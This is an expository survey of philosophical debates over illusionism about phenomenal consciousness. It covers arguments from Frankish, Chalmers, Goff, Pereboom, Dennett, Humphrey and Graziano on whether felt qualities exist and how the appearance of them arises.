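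Schwitzgebel's curve shows how a concept might be loaded without its users noticing. Someone can understand every symbol in y = x² − 2x + 2 and sincerely wonder whether the curve crosses the x-axis, though the meaning of the symbols already settles that it does not. An illusionist can say that people likewise understand the phrase "what headaches, images and fears have in common" and wonder whether it describes a brain process, though nothing physical could fit it. This would also explain why so many philosophers are both physicalists and realists without noticing any conflict.

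The comparison shows that a concept can have hidden loading, but not that the concept of consciousness does. The conceivability of zombies does not show this either, though most of the philosophers who answered the PhilPapers question on them thought them at least conceivable. If zombies are conceivable, the concept of consciousness does not *guarantee* that a physical duplicate of a person is conscious, but Kammerer needs the concept to *exclude* purely physical things. The everyday concept of water, for example, does not guarantee that water is H₂O, but it does not rule this out either.

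Kripke's remark that anything that feels like pain is pain offers better support. If people think a pain's whole nature is how it feels, then nothing with a hidden neural nature could quite fit their idea of pain. Tartaglia's point that people understand phenomenal redness as private offers similar support. A realist like Schwitzgebel will reply that these are theories about pain and redness, and that people could give up the theories and still believe in pain and redness.

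Rosenthal and Weisberg (2025), in *Concepts and definitions of consciousness*, distinguish "scrutable" concepts of consciousness, which allow an informative explanation of it in other terms, from "inscrutable" ones, which block one. Schwitzgebel hopes his examples lead readers to a scrutable concept, but Kammerer's argument implies they lead to an inscrutable one.

An illusionist could use "phenomenal consciousness" as a name for the physical states that people really have, and say that it exists but is not quite what it seemed. This is weak illusionism, and it would spare the illusionist from telling people that phenomenal pain does not exist. Kammerer thinks illusionists should resist this temptation, because it would save realism only in words. If nothing fits what realists mean by the term, then someone who gives it a new meaning and says that phenomenal consciousness exists has not agreed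 with them, though they will think he has.

A word can be redefined without misleading anyone. Physicists kept the word "atom", which comes from the Greek for "uncuttable", after they had split atoms. Whether keeping the term "phenomenal consciousness" is misleading depends on how much of the old concept survives. If Schwitzgebel is right that the doubtful claims were never part of the concept, nobody needs to redefine anything. Kammerer's advice therefore depends on his claim that the concept includes them.

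### Which definitions leave something to deny

In *Illusionism and Definitions of Phenomenal Consciousness*, the philosopher Takuya Niikawa (2021) tries to explain why some philosophers think the existence of phenomenal consciousness cannot reasonably be doubted while others doubt it. Either the two sides use the term in different senses, or they use it in the same sense and really disagree. Niikawa starts from the standard definition as the philosopher Daniel Stoljar analyses it. A state is phenomenally conscious if, roughly, there is some way the person feels in virtue of being in it. A headache meets this definition, but naturally losing a hair does not. Niikawa thinks that even illusionists accept that headaches feel like something in this ordinary sense.

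He then adds conditions one at a time, mostly from Frankish's language game, and asks whether one could reasonably doubt that any feeling meets them.

| Condition added to the ordinary definition | Open to reasonable doubt? |
|---|---|
| The feeling is what a person picks out by attending inwardly | No |
| It seems different from anything physical or functional | No |
| It is different from anything physical or functional | Yes |
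| It includes colours, tastes and smells as people experience them | No |
| It is ineffable, intrinsic or radically private | Yes |
| If people seem to feel something, they do | Depends on whether the definition also makes feelings non-physical or adds features such as privacy |

So illusionists have something worth denying only if the definition of phenomenal consciousness includes a condition that can reasonably be doubted. Niikawa sets aside ineffability and privacy, since almost no realist now accepts them, and says that intrinsicality is not a standard part of the definition either. The remaining condition is that feelings are different from anything physical or functional, which illusionists include in the definition and their opponents do not. Niikawa concludes that the disagreement is fundamentally about terminology.

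Illusionists can say that the term "phenomenal consciousness" became widespread along with the thought experiments about zombies and Mary, and that without them the plain word "consciousness" would do. Their opponents can reply that "what it is like" is the standard definition, and that a special term helps make clear that this definition is not about function.

Kammerer's later argument challenges this conclusion. Niikawa treats the non-physical condition as something a philosopher can add or leave out. But if the ordinary idea of a feeling already contains that condition, choosing a shorter definition doesn't remove it. The two sides would then disagree about what people's concept implies, which they could investigate, and not just about which definition to adopt.

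### A creature with every quasi-phenomenal property

We can find out how much of the dispute is verbal by imagining a creature that has every quasi-phenomenal property a person has, and whose introspective mechanisms respond to those properties as a person's do. When it has a toothache, it groans, cannot concentrate, wants the pain to stop, and sincerely judges that the pain has an awful throb. Is it missing anything that we have?

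If a creature has inner states that work just as ours do, does it lack anything we have? An illusionist says no, because neither the creature nor we have felt qualities. Many functionalists also say no, but they think the creature has felt qualities, because having them is just being in states that work this way. These functionalists and the illusionist agree about everything in the creature and disagree about what to call it, so their dispute is mostly verbal.

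Radical realists say that the creature could lack the throb itself, even if the laws of nature ensure that the throb is present, so their disagreement with illusionists is not verbal. Identity theorists may also say that something is missing if the creature has no C-fibres or anything like them, since they think pain is a particular kind of brain state. They disagree with illusionists about which physical states matter, and illusionists will ask why the brain state they pick should be called the feeling when the creature groans and complains just as much without it.

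Schwitzgebel's definition doesn't settle this, because he designed it to leave such questions open. Until he chooses one of the other answers, no one can tell whether he disagrees with Frankish about more than a word. His snail may be a better test than the imaginary creature, since it presumably has no introspective mechanism that could produce the illusion. Someone who thinks the snail might still feel something, beyond its sensory states and reactions to touch, believes in something that illusionists deny.

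Commenting on the philosopher Georges Rey, Frankish predicts that ordinary people will give conflicting answers about whether robots that behave like humans are conscious. He expects people to think the robots are conscious while dealing with them, but to feel sure they are not when thinking about how engineers made them. He thinks this conflict may lead people to revise or replace their concept of consciousness. The conflict would also be a problem for Schwitzgebel, whose definition works only if its examples lead people to one obvious concept.

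## The arguments for illusionism

Almost everyone finds it obvious that pains have a feel, so illusionists need strong reasons for denying it. Frankish offers several arguments, which he presents as showing that the view is attractive, not as conclusive. Some are mainly objections to radical realism, while others are objections to conservative realism.

### The argument from anomaly

Frankish reasons about felt qualities much as a sceptic reasons about psychokinesis:

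1. Felt qualities seem to resist physical explanation, and people can detect them only in their own case.
2. When something seems to resist physical explanation, or shows up from only one viewpoint, the simplest explanation is that it is an illusion, provided that people could be mistaken about it.
3. People could be mistaken about felt qualities.
4. So felt qualities are probably an illusion.

Illusionists can use their opponents' evidence to support the first premise. The explanatory gap and the thought experiments about zombies and Mary all suggest that felt qualities resist physical explanation, and Frankish thinks these considerations support illusionism at least as well as they support dualism.

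Illusionists also have to show that people could be mistaken about having felt qualities. Frankish imagines a "representational zombie", a person who has felt qualities but whose mind does not represent them. She could not believe that she had them, remember them, report them or act on them. So people can be aware of felt qualities only by representing them, and representations can be wrong. Someone who doubts what she sees can move closer or use an instrument, but she can check introspection only by introspecting again. Scientists who inspect her brain from outside do not find the qualities that introspection represents. Philosophers who believe in acquaintance, a direct awareness that involves no representation, deny that people must represent felt qualities to be aware of them.

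Philip Goff (2016), in *Is Realism about Consciousness Compatible with a Scientifically Respectable World View?*, questions whether a belief is suspect just because it is anomalous. An anomalous belief may contradict what science has found, like the belief that the world is less than 10,000 years old, or it may merely go beyond what science requires, like belief in a God who never intervenes. Goff thinks realism about felt qualities goes beyond science without contradicting it. He sees nothing wrong with this if people have a reason to believe in felt qualities. He thinks introspection gives them one, just as sight gives them a reason to believe in tables, even though both are sometimes wrong.

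Goff suspects that illusionists trust only observations that other people can repeat, because science has done so well by relying on such observations. He replies that Galileo proposed to describe matter mathematically only after moving colours, tastes and smells out of matter and into the soul of the perceiver. Physicists then succeeded with what remained, such as size, shape and motion. Goff argues that their success while ignoring sensory qualities is no reason to think that there are none.

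This is a good reply to anyone who doubts felt qualities just because physicists never mention them. It is less effective against Frankish, who relies on the fact that nobody can check introspection, whereas people can check that a table is there by touching it or asking someone else to look. Goff accepts that this is a disadvantage of introspection but doesn't think it is a reason to ignore it. Frankish thinks we should prefer modest changes in theory to radical ones, especially when human introspection is the only reason for a radical one. So they disagree about how much weight to give evidence that nobody can check. Conservative realists need not take a side, because they expect a physical explanation of felt qualities and so deny that there is an anomaly.

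### The argument from causal power

Pain makes people drop hot pans, and the memory of it makes them more careful. Common sense puts this down to how pain feels. If the feel is not physical, it is hard to see how it could have such effects. Goff, who rejects the argument, sets it out roughly like this:

1. There is good evidence that every physical event has a sufficient physical cause.
2. Felt qualities are not physical.
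3. If felt qualities had physical effects, some physical events would have a non-physical cause instead of a physical one.
4. So either felt qualities have no physical effects, or their existence conflicts with good evidence.

The third premise assumes that the effects of feelings do not routinely have two sufficient causes, as a death from two fatal bullets does. Illusionists find both options in the conclusion unattractive and think it is better to deny that felt qualities exist. The argument does not affect conservative realists, who reject the second premise.

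A radical realist may question the first premise. Paul Churchland argued that a non-physical influence on the brain would violate the laws of conservation of energy and momentum. But David Papineau has pointed out that these laws do not determine which basic forces exist. A mental force could conserve energy if it returned all the energy it took. Goff complains that philosophers often state that the physical world is causally closed but rarely defend the claim.

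Goff's main answer, which works even if the physical world is closed, is Russellian monism, a view that Bertrand Russell and the physicist Arthur Eddington developed separately in the 1920s. Physicists describe mass by what it does, which is attract other masses and resist acceleration. Neuroscientists describe a brain state by its causes, its effects and its chemical parts, and other scientists describe those parts by what they do. None of these descriptions covers what the state is in itself. Suppose that whenever people are hungry, there is activity in a certain part of the hypothalamus. A Russellian monist can say that the feeling of hunger is the inner nature of that activity, which neuroscientists know from outside and the hungry person knows from inside. The hunger and the activity are then one state, so when the activity causes someone to go to the kitchen, the hunger does too.

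Frankish objected that Russellian monism gives consciousness causal power only by making all physical causation phenomenal. Goff replied that Russellian monists need not be panpsychists. They can say that feelings are the inner nature of some brain states and that other things have a different kind of inner nature.

Frankish then conceded that the view need not contradict science, but he still objects that it explains nothing. An inner nature makes no difference to how a physical thing behaves, so the theory makes no predictions. Its only data are moments of introspection, which people cannot compare with other people's or reliably compare with their own past ones. He calls the inner natures a "fifth wheel" that serves only to support people's conviction that they have direct access to felt qualities. He might fall back on the view if every standard attempt to explain consciousness failed.

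Goff could accept that Russellian monism predicts nothing, since he offers it as a way to fit together two things he thinks we have reason to believe. But the view does not fully restore the common-sense picture. If the same activity in the hypothalamus could have had a different inner nature, the person would have gone to the kitchen either way. The hunger causes the trip, but it is not clear that the way hunger feels plays any part.

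Illusionists face a similar problem, because qualities that do not exist cannot cause anything. Frankish first answered that felt qualities affect people the way characters in a story do. Georges Rey pointed out that the representations have the effects, not the things they represent, and Frankish agreed that his wording had been loose. On the corrected account, people dread the dentist because their brains represent pain as awful. Illusionists can therefore still say that people act because of something they detect by introspection, but not that they act because of its felt quality.

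### The meta-problem and the debunking argument

If felt qualities play no part in causing people to believe in them, it is hard to see why anyone should trust the belief.

Chalmers defines the meta-problem as the problem of explaining "problem intuitions", which are people's dispositions to say and judge that consciousness is puzzling. The central ones are that consciousness is hard to explain and that it is not physical. Others concern knowledge, such as the thought that Mary learns something, and possibility, such as the thought that there could be zombies. Because what people say about consciousness is behaviour, the meta-problem is strictly one of the easy problems. Chalmers thinks that psychologists and neuroscientists may solve it in terms that leave open whether anyone is phenomenally conscious. He is not an illusionist, but he has said that he would be one if he were a materialist,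 and he considers debunking arguments the best arguments for the view.

A debunking argument explains away a belief by showing where it comes from. If weather balloons and nervous expectation fully explain why people report alien spacecraft, the reports are no longer evidence of alien spacecraft. Chalmers states the argument about consciousness in two premises, which amount to this:

1. Our beliefs about consciousness have a correct explanation that does not depend on consciousness.
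2. If they have such an explanation, we have no justification for them.
3. So we have no justification for our beliefs about consciousness.

The debunking argument concludes that our beliefs in phenomenal consciousness lack support, not that they are false, but anyone who accepts it has little reason to be a realist. Frankish's version, aimed at dualists, is that zombies would claim to be conscious as firmly as we do, and for the same physical reasons, so our own claims are no evidence that we are conscious.

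Chalmers thinks a realist can resist in several ways. He argued in *The Content and Epistemology of Phenomenal Belief* (2003) that beliefs about experiences are partly made up of those experiences. Someone who attends to the red of a tomato and thinks "I am having this experience" has a belief that contains the experience. A zombie would say the same words but not have the same belief. An explanation of the words could therefore leave out consciousness, but an explanation of the belief could not. He also thinks acquaintance with the experience might justify the belief, whatever caused it.

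His other reply is that an explanation can depend on something it does not mention. A physicist could explain why you believe there is a table in front of you by describing particles, light and your nervous system, without mentioning a table. This does not debunk your belief, because the particles make up a table and the table causes the belief. Similarly, consciousness might be involved in an explanation of our beliefs about it even if the explanation does not mention it. The debunking argument succeeds only if consciousness neither causes anything in the explanation nor makes up any part of it, and solving the meta-problem would not by itself show that.

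Chalmers still finds the situation uncomfortable, and he turns this discomfort into a second argument:

1. Our intuitions about consciousness have an explanation that does not depend on consciousness.
2. If so, and if the intuitions are correct, it is a coincidence that they are correct.
3. It is not a coincidence.
4. So the intuitions are not correct.

This version concerns only what people are disposed to say and judge, so saying that experiences are part of beliefs does not help the realist. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had made a similar point about Chalmers's own papers. If consciousness has no effects, the physical causes that made Chalmers type them would have produced the same papers in a zombie world, and the papers are right in our world only by "a separate and additional miracle".

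To avoid the coincidence, Chalmers prefers a view he calls realizationism. A scientific explanation of our intuitions might describe roles in the brain without saying what fills them, just as a club's rules might describe the treasurer's job without naming the treasurer. If consciousness fills some of those roles, it helps cause our belief in it and is part of the correct explanation, even though the explanation doesn't name it. Russellian monists and some physicalists can adopt this view. But if something else could have filled the same roles, it still seems lucky that consciousness does. Chalmers mentions a proposal by the philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch that might remove the luck. It holds that feelings are by their nature causal powers and, in a strong version, that nothing but a feeling could have the same effects.

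In *Consciousness and Coincidence*, Pautz (2020) questioned how Chalmers had stated the coincidence, proposed a different statement, and considered illusionism as one response. When Chalmers replied to his commentators, he devoted a separate article to the argument, *Debunking arguments for illusionism about consciousness* (2020).

This is less of a problem for physicalists who are realists, provided that the brain states they identify with consciousness cause people's reports of it. Chalmers uses this condition to test scientific theories of consciousness. According to integrated information theory, a system is conscious to the degree that it integrates information in a certain way. But the theory also implies that a computer simulation of any highly integrated system could make the same reports with no integration. Integration then seems to play no essential role in explaining why people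 say they are conscious, which gives some reason to doubt that it is the basis of consciousness.

The first premise of the debunking argument may be hard to establish. White (2021), in *Thoughts on Chalmers' "Meta-problem"*, argues that every main position on the hard problem can explain why people find consciousness puzzling, and that nobody can pick the correct explanation without already assuming one of these positions. Dualists can say that people report felt qualities because they have them. Illusionists can answer that the explanation without felt qualities is simpler. But a simpler explanation is better only if it covers everything that needs explaining, and realists think this one does not. Chalmers concluded in 2018 that neither side had a satisfactory answer to the charge that its view is absurd. He thought realists still had to show how consciousness is bound up with the processes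 behind our reports, and illusionists had to explain how having a mind without phenomenal consciousness could be like *this*.

### Pereboom on Mary and zombies

Some philosophers find illusionism attractive because it offers a way to answer the arguments against physicalism. The American philosopher Derk Pereboom developed this idea in *Consciousness and the Prospects of Physicalism* (2011), using a comparison with colour. Sight arguably represents a lemon as having a yellow that resembles the sensation it causes, though nothing in the lemon's skin does. Pereboom suggests that introspection may likewise represent experiences as having a qualitative nature that they lack. He calls this the qualitative inaccuracy hypothesis, and claims only that it is an open possibility. An answer to the anti-physicalists needs no more than that:

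1. The arguments from Mary and from zombies assume that experiences have the qualitative nature that introspection represents them as having.
2. For all anyone knows, introspection is wrong about this.
3. If it is wrong, Mary learns no new fact about the nature of her experience, and zombies lack nothing that people have.
4. So the arguments do not show that physicalism is false.

When Mary first sees a tomato, she comes to believe that her experience has a certain indescribable reddish nature. On Pereboom's hypothesis, this belief is false, so she has not learned a fact that was missing from her books. The true nature of her experience is physical, and she could have learned about it in her room.

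Whether zombies are possible depends on what they are supposed to lack. If they lack the qualitative nature that introspection represents experiences as having, we lack it too, and a zombie world is just like ours. If they lack the property that our experiences really have, they are not physical duplicates of us, because that property is physical.

Mary still seems to learn how seeing red *seems* to the person who sees it. An illusionist can say that her books described exactly how introspection would represent the experience, and that she has now entered the state they described. Similarly, knowing everything about fevers does not give someone a fever, and a person with that knowledge learns no further medical fact by catching one. Anti-physicalists will reply that the patient does learn how a fever feels, and that this is what is in dispute.

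The second premise also conflicts with the thesis of revelation, which holds that having an experience reveals the essence of its felt quality. Goff and Martine Nida-Rümelin have used this thesis to argue against physicalism. Liu (2020), in *Explaining the Intuition of Revelation*, points out that the thesis, if true, can explain why people find it intuitive, and she assesses Pereboom's hypothesis as an alternative physicalist explanation. Illusionists have to explain more than an ordinary mistake, because introspection seems to leave nothing hidden.

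### Physicalists who keep felt qualities

A physicalist can answer the Mary and zombie arguments without accepting any illusion about felt qualities. The most popular way to do so is the phenomenal concept strategy. Its supporters say that people have two unconnected ways of thinking about the same brain states. We form scientific concepts from observation and theory, and phenomenal concepts by introspection. You cannot work out from a complete map which point on it is *here*, but *here* is not an extra place. Similarly, someone with every physical concept might be unable to work out what red looks like even though the look of red is physical.

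Katalin Balog's version of the strategy explains why phenomenal concepts seem so intimate by holding that the concept of an experience is partly made up of the experience itself, much as a quotation contains the words it refers to. This gives people a direct grasp of their experiences that is unlike anything in neuroscience, so there seems to be a gap between experience and what neuroscience describes, even if there is none. Her later paper *The Abolition of Phenomena* (2023) argues that strong illusionism can be rejected a priori, without new evidence about the brain.

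Frankish thinks the strategy explains at best why felt qualities seem non-physical, not how they could be physical. We might have an equally direct concept of a belief, say, and feel no resistance to the idea that beliefs are physical. Nor would a concept of a mere *something*, which might or might not be a feel, puzzle anyone. He concludes that felt qualities puzzle us because of what phenomenal concepts represent, not because those concepts are isolated from others.

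Papineau, another physicalist, partly agrees. In *Response to Chalmers' 'The Meta-Problem of Consciousness'* (2019), he argues that consciousness puzzles people because they start with a strong intuition that the mind is distinct from the brain, and then wonder how the brain could produce it. He doesn't think the puzzlement comes from being unable to deduce felt qualities from physical facts, because plenty of other facts seem equally hard to deduce and do not cause the same perplexity. He thinks that the intuition is false and that psychologists should find out why people have it, but that consciousness is real.

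Chalmers does not think this removes the hard problem. Someone can give up the belief that consciousness is non-physical or intrinsic and still ask why it is like anything to have a brain. He therefore thinks that an illusionist who wants to dissolve the hard problem must deny that consciousness exists. Papineau replies that the hard problem may be one of two things. If it is the feeling that consciousness must be something extra, physicalists can say the feeling is mistaken. If it is the impossibility of deducing felt qualities from physical facts, they can accept that impossibility, because two independent concepts can refer to one thing.

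Papineau is right that a failure of deduction does not prove that there are two things. But a physicalist who relies on phenomenal concepts also has to give a physical account of those concepts, and Chalmers's "master argument" challenges anyone to do so:

1. Either we can conceive of a physical duplicate of a person who lacks phenomenal concepts, or we cannot.
2. If we can, the physical facts do not fully explain phenomenal concepts.
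3. If we cannot, zombies have phenomenal concepts too. But our knowledge of our own experiences is different from a zombie's, so phenomenal concepts do not explain it.
4. So phenomenal concepts either lack a physical explanation or fail to explain what we know about our experiences.

Sasaki (2025), in *The Phenomenal Concept Strategy and the Master Argument*, reviews the existing replies and proposes a new one, the "illusionist option". An illusionist would naturally object to the claim that we know our experiences in a way that zombies do not. If nobody has felt qualities, zombies are in the same position as we are, and one physical account of phenomenal concepts can explain the beliefs of both. This would save the strategy, but most of its supporters adopted it to keep felt qualities, which they would have to give up.

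Jesse Prinz thinks that both dualists and illusionists expect too much of physicalism. On his view, scientists infer identities from correlations and partial explanations rather than deducing them. If a theory of the brain explains enough features of consciousness, he thinks we are entitled to identify consciousness with the brain processes the theory describes, without explaining anything further. Frankish answers that we normally expect to understand an identity once we have accepted it, and that an explanation that leaves out the feeling itself is "too partial".

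Prinz treats consciousness as an exception because he thinks we know our experiences by having them. On his view, the brain states that constitute experiences are directly available to thought and reveal the subjective way they present the world. For example, our minds impose the sharp boundaries we see between colours. Frankish accepts that access to a state representing a tomato would inform someone about the tomato, but he does not see how it would reveal the nature of the state itself.

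Prinz also doubts that illusionism makes the explanatory task easier, since explaining the illusion may take much the same resources as explaining consciousness. Frankish replies that the more magical something seems, the easier it usually is to fake. This is true of spoon bending, but the reply works for feelings only if something can seem to be a feeling without anyone feeling anything.

### Having an experience and knowing about it

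All these arguments allow that felt qualities could have existed. Shabasson (2024), in *Having Experience and Knowing Experience*, makes the stronger claim that the idea of them is incoherent. Realists usually think that a conscious person has an experience and is also aware of what it is like. His argument is that nobody can fit these together:

1. If phenomenal consciousness is real, it consists of experience alone, of awareness alone, of experience with awareness that can be mistaken, or of experience with awareness that cannot be.
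2. None of these is coherent.
3. So phenomenal consciousness is not real.

To show that awareness cannot be mistaken, Shabasson imagines a chamber with two settings. On the first, you spend ten minutes in excruciating pain, but you are aware of it as great pleasure and remember it that way. On the second, you have intense pleasure that you are aware of as agony. He bets that you would choose the first. If so, you care only about how the experience is presented to you, not about the experience itself.

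Awareness without an experience fares no better, because awareness has to be *of* something. If the awareness of pain is about itself and represents itself as painful, then it is an experience after all. An experience without awareness also fares no better, since it would leave us like Frankish's representational zombie. In an example Shabasson adapts from Frankish, you must choose between two anaesthetics before knee surgery. One prevents the pain, and the other lets it occur but stops you from ever being aware of it. You would have no reason to prefer one over the other.

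That leaves an experience together with awareness that cannot be wrong, which many realists believe in. Shabasson argues that on this view nobody could have an experience without knowing that it was one, so any definition of an experience would have to mention this knowledge. But a person can know that something is an experience only if it is one, so the definition is circular. He compares it to the philosopher J. A. Burgess's example of defining a cow as anything that Prince Charles knows to be a cow.

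The step about definitions is the weakest. Shabasson objects that if the definition of experience leaves out knowledge, someone could have an experience without knowing it, but this does not follow if the rest of the definition guarantees the knowledge. A definition of "triangle", for example, can leave out that the angles of a flat triangle add up to 180 degrees, because this follows from having three straight sides. A realist can similarly say that whatever makes something an experience guarantees that whoever has it knows about it. The objection also does not affect realists who think that experience is too basic to define.

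The chamber example is more persuasive, though it may not prove enough. A physicalist might accept that people can mistake an itch for a mild sting without accepting that they could mistake agony for bliss. Shabasson counts awareness as fallible if any error is possible, but the chamber requires an error that is total and lasting. His example works against a realist who thinks that a feeling and our awareness of it are entirely separate, and it gives others a reason to deny that separation.

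Shabasson calls illusionism only probably true because mysterians could reply that phenomenal consciousness is real but human minds are too limited to form a coherent idea of it. He imagines cleverer aliens who have a coherent account, but doubts that we would recognise it as an account of consciousness, since it would contradict so many of our central intuitions. Schwitzgebel, who compares consciousness to the Earth, would expect us to recognise it.

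## Theories of how the appearance arises

Even if the arguments for illusionism succeed, someone with a toothache will still find it obvious that the pain has a feel. Illusionists must explain why, a task Frankish calls the illusion problem. The inner state that misleads this person cannot itself have a felt quality, so illusionists need representations they can describe entirely by their causes, their effects and their place in the rest of the mind.

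A solution also has to explain why felt qualities seem simple, private, hard to put into words and impossible to account for by describing the brain, and why this impression is so strong.

Most illusionists start from the idea that introspection is incomplete. Georges Rey compares people to a child in a dark cinema who thinks the cartoon animals are real. The child makes this mistake because human vision does not register the separate frames. Introspection might likewise leave out nearly all the detail of a brain state and present what remains as one simple quality. Pereboom's hypothesis that introspection misrepresents experiences does not depend on any particular mechanism, but other illusionists have proposed one.

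### The user illusion

In *Consciousness Explained*, Dennett compared people's view of their own minds to a computer desktop. The computer contains no tiny folders, but pictures of them let people control it without knowing how it works. Dennett calls this a user illusion, and thinks the brain represents its own activity in a similarly crude and useful way. As Frankish notes, Dennett also stresses that the brain, unlike the computer, has no screen and no user looking at it. It has many unconscious systems with limited access to one another, and the illusion shows up in what the whole person is inclined to think and say.

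In *Why and How Does Consciousness Seem the Way it Seems?*, Dennett (2015) argues that the brain does not need an inner screen with colours on it. The eye converts light into electrical impulses in nerve fibres, and people easily imagine that the brain must convert the impulses back into something coloured. Dennett imagines showing a film to Stone Age hunters. They would soon understand how a reel of film stores colours, because each frame has small patches of colour on it. A DVD might strike them as magic, because they would expect anything that stores colours to be coloured.

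A DVD player turns its signal back into colours for viewers, so Dennett adds the example of a drone that scans its video feed for red crosses to avoid attacking ambulances. The drone can find a red cross in the digital signal without displaying the picture on an internal screen, and he thinks the brain can likewise judge from patterns of nerve impulses that there is a red stripe. The example shows that a system can detect red without felt redness. Few realists doubted this, but they think that people, unlike the drone, do feel redness.

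Dennett still has to explain why people seem to find such qualities in the world, and he borrows an idea from David Hume. According to Hume, when a ball hits a window, we expect the window to break because we have seen many similar events, and we mistake this expectation for seeing causation in the collision itself. Dennett thinks we make the same kind of mistake when a baby looks cute. The brain constantly predicts what will happen next, including what the person will be inclined to do. Someone walking up to a crib expects to want to cuddle the baby. The urge arrives as predicted, no error signal follows, and the baby seems to have a property, cuteness, that produced the urge.

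Colours are harder to explain this way, because nobody expects to do anything in particular when they see navy blue. Dennett returns to Mr Clapgras, the imaginary patient who still names colours correctly but whose feelings about them have reversed. Clapgras is surprised that breaking an egg into a frying pan on a sunny morning no longer makes him smile, so he must have expected to smile. Dennett concludes that colours arouse many expectations that people notice only when something violates them.

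Cuteness suits Dennett's argument because most people will accept that it depends on how they react. But their reactions include an urge that seems to feel a certain way. Dennett puts "felt" in quotation marks when he describes this urge, and his explanation works only if the urge needs no feel. A realist can therefore accept everything he says about the baby and still ask why the urge seems to feel a certain way.

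Dennett also recounts a test that the philosopher Ned Block took, in which words flashed to the left or right of a central point. Block was better with words on the right, as people usually are when the left half of the brain handles language, and reported that the words on the left had looked blurry. Dennett asked whether the words were hard to read because they looked blurry, or seemed blurry because they were hard to read. Block admitted that he could not tell by introspection. Dennett thinks the difficulty came first. Even if he is right, a realist can say that the difficulty really made the words look blurry.

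His explanation of why qualities seem simple is more convincing. He suggests that if we saw as coarsely as we smell, a passing bird would make the whole sky go "all birdish", and we could not say what that was like. The character of each note in a musical scale also seems impossible to analyse, but the music researcher David Huron has traced it to complex properties of how the brain represents the notes. So a quality can seem simple even when the person is responding to something complicated.

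Dennett suspects that introspection is coarse partly because people have to describe their minds to one another. He draws an analogy with the language of Rossel Island, which has ninety sounds and thousands of verb forms. The linguist Stephen Levinson suggests that it grew so complex because the islanders rarely had to talk to outsiders. Contact with foreigners tends to simplify a language, and Dennett speculates that talking to other people has similarly simplified what each of us can notice about ourselves. This might explain why people lack words for their experiences, but not why an experience seems to have a quality that words fail to capture.

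### Humphrey's impossible object

Nicholas Humphrey also traces felt qualities to people's reactions, but proposes a more specific mechanism and an evolutionary history for it. Marcinčinová (2024), in *Phenomenal Consciousness as an Evolutionary Invention*, describes how his theory developed. In this theory, animals first evaluated stimuli through their responses to them. Over time these responses became internal to the brain, where they began to interact with incoming sensory signals. The resulting activity runs in loops, which prolong it, and it can settle into a stable, repeating pattern. An animal that monitors this pattern in itself gets the impression of an unearthly quality.

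Humphrey named the pattern an "ipsundrum" and compared it to an object built by the psychologist Richard Gregory, which Humphrey calls the Gregundrum. The object looks like a solid Penrose triangle from exactly one angle and like an ungainly construction from everywhere else. A Penrose triangle is a drawing of three solid bars that seem to join at right angles into a closed triangle, which is impossible in three dimensions. Humphrey proposed that the ipsundrum likewise looks like ordinary neural activity to a scientist but seems to have a felt quality to the animal that has it.

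Frankish uses Humphrey's Gregundrum, an object that looks like an impossible triangle from one angle, to show that a concept can be useful while badly misrepresenting what it applies to. The best way to identify a Gregundrum is to see whether it can look like the impossible triangle. Similarly, people's concept of phenomenal redness might pick out a messy set of brain states that have nothing in common except that they make people apply the concept. However, an observer can walk round a Gregundrum and see how it works, whereas people can look at their own pain from another angle only through a brain scan, and a realist will say that the scan shows something else. Humphrey has since dropped the comparison.

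Humphrey still claims that evolution favoured these loops. On his account, animals that enjoy their sensations want to stay alive to have more of them, which is a stronger motive than an instinct for survival. People also project the qualities of their sensations onto things around them, so the world seems worth exploring. They come to think of themselves, and then of others, as selves with rich inner lives, which helps them predict what others will do. Humphrey calls the resulting way of life the "soul niche". He thinks it owes much to culture, and that the fear of death is one of its drawbacks.

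Part of Humphrey's evidence is a 1974 case study he published with two colleagues. The patient, H.D., had been blind since childhood when an operation in her twenties partly restored her sight, though her visual cortex no longer worked. She could recognise objects and was learning to find her way about by eye, yet she insisted that she was still blind, and she became depressed. Humphrey concludes that she had recovered the ability to detect things but not the sensations that make seeing worthwhile. The evidence for this is weak, because it comes from a single patient whose disappointment with the operation could also explain her unhappiness. A realist can also accept Humphrey's reading and say that the sensations she lacked were real felt qualities.

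Critics ask why the illusion would have evolved, since an animal without it might still develop some sense of itself and of others. Humphrey agrees that it might, though he thinks both would be limited. He answers that phenomenal consciousness gave animals a new interest in life rather than a new skill. This claim is hard to test because there is no particular task that an animal without the illusion should fail. Other illusionists doubt that the illusion has a function. According to Marcinčinová, Frankish suggested in 2022 that it is probably a by-product of introspection, although in 2016 he had called Humphrey's case for its usefulness powerful.

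Humphrey's move to "surrealism" reflects how he now understands sensations. He says that a person's sensation is a picture of how she evaluates a stimulus, and that her brain paints it using "a paintbox of phenomenal concepts". He thinks the picture can use whatever colours suit its purpose, and that it is absurd to suppose someone could feel a feel that does not exist. The name comes from Picasso's idea of a likeness more real than reality.

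Frankish sees two ways to understand this. Humphrey may mean that sensations depict real responses as having qualities that the responses lack. This is still illusionism, and the distortion could be useful, just as a performance of *King Lear* moves people more than sociological reports about parents and children would. Or he may mean that depicting the responses brings a felt quality into existence. This is realism, and he would have to explain how it happens. Frankish thinks the first reading fits better, because when Humphrey defends the reality of sensations he usually stresses that people's relation to the stimulus is real.

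### A robot that reports on an apple

Graziano (2016), in *Consciousness Engineered*, explains the appearance in terms of covert attention, the brain's deeper processing of some signals at the expense of others. Covert attention can shift from a page to a noise outside without eye movement. He introduces the theory by asking how an engineer could build a robot that insists it is conscious of an apple.

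The engineer first gives the robot a simplified model of the apple, including its colour, shape and location. The engineer also gives it a language system that answers questions by searching the robot's models. When asked what is there, the robot says there is a red, round apple. But it cannot say whether it is aware of the apple, because it has no information about awareness or about itself. The engineer then adds a model of the robot, including its body and its past. The robot can now say how tall it is and that it grew up in Buffalo, but it still cannot describe any mental relation between itself and the apple.

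Finally, the engineer adds a model of the robot's attention, which Graziano calls an attention schema. The robot needs this model only to track and control its attention, so the model leaves out neurons and competing signals. It might describe attention as a private, internal grasp of things that enables the robot to react to them. When the engineer asks again, the robot says that it has mental possession of the apple. If asked about the physical properties of this possession, the robot says that it has none and is an essence inside the robot. The robot is describing its attention as well as its model allows, and the description sounds magical only because the model omits the mechanism.

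Graziano thinks human brains contain a similar model of attention. They have a body schema, a simplified model of the body that helps to control movement, and he argues that attention is just as worth modelling. On his view, an attention schema does not require language, since a rat could use one without being able to report what it contains. The theory also explains why being conscious of a colour seems to involve the same kind of awareness as being conscious of a memory or an emotion, because people can attend to any of them.

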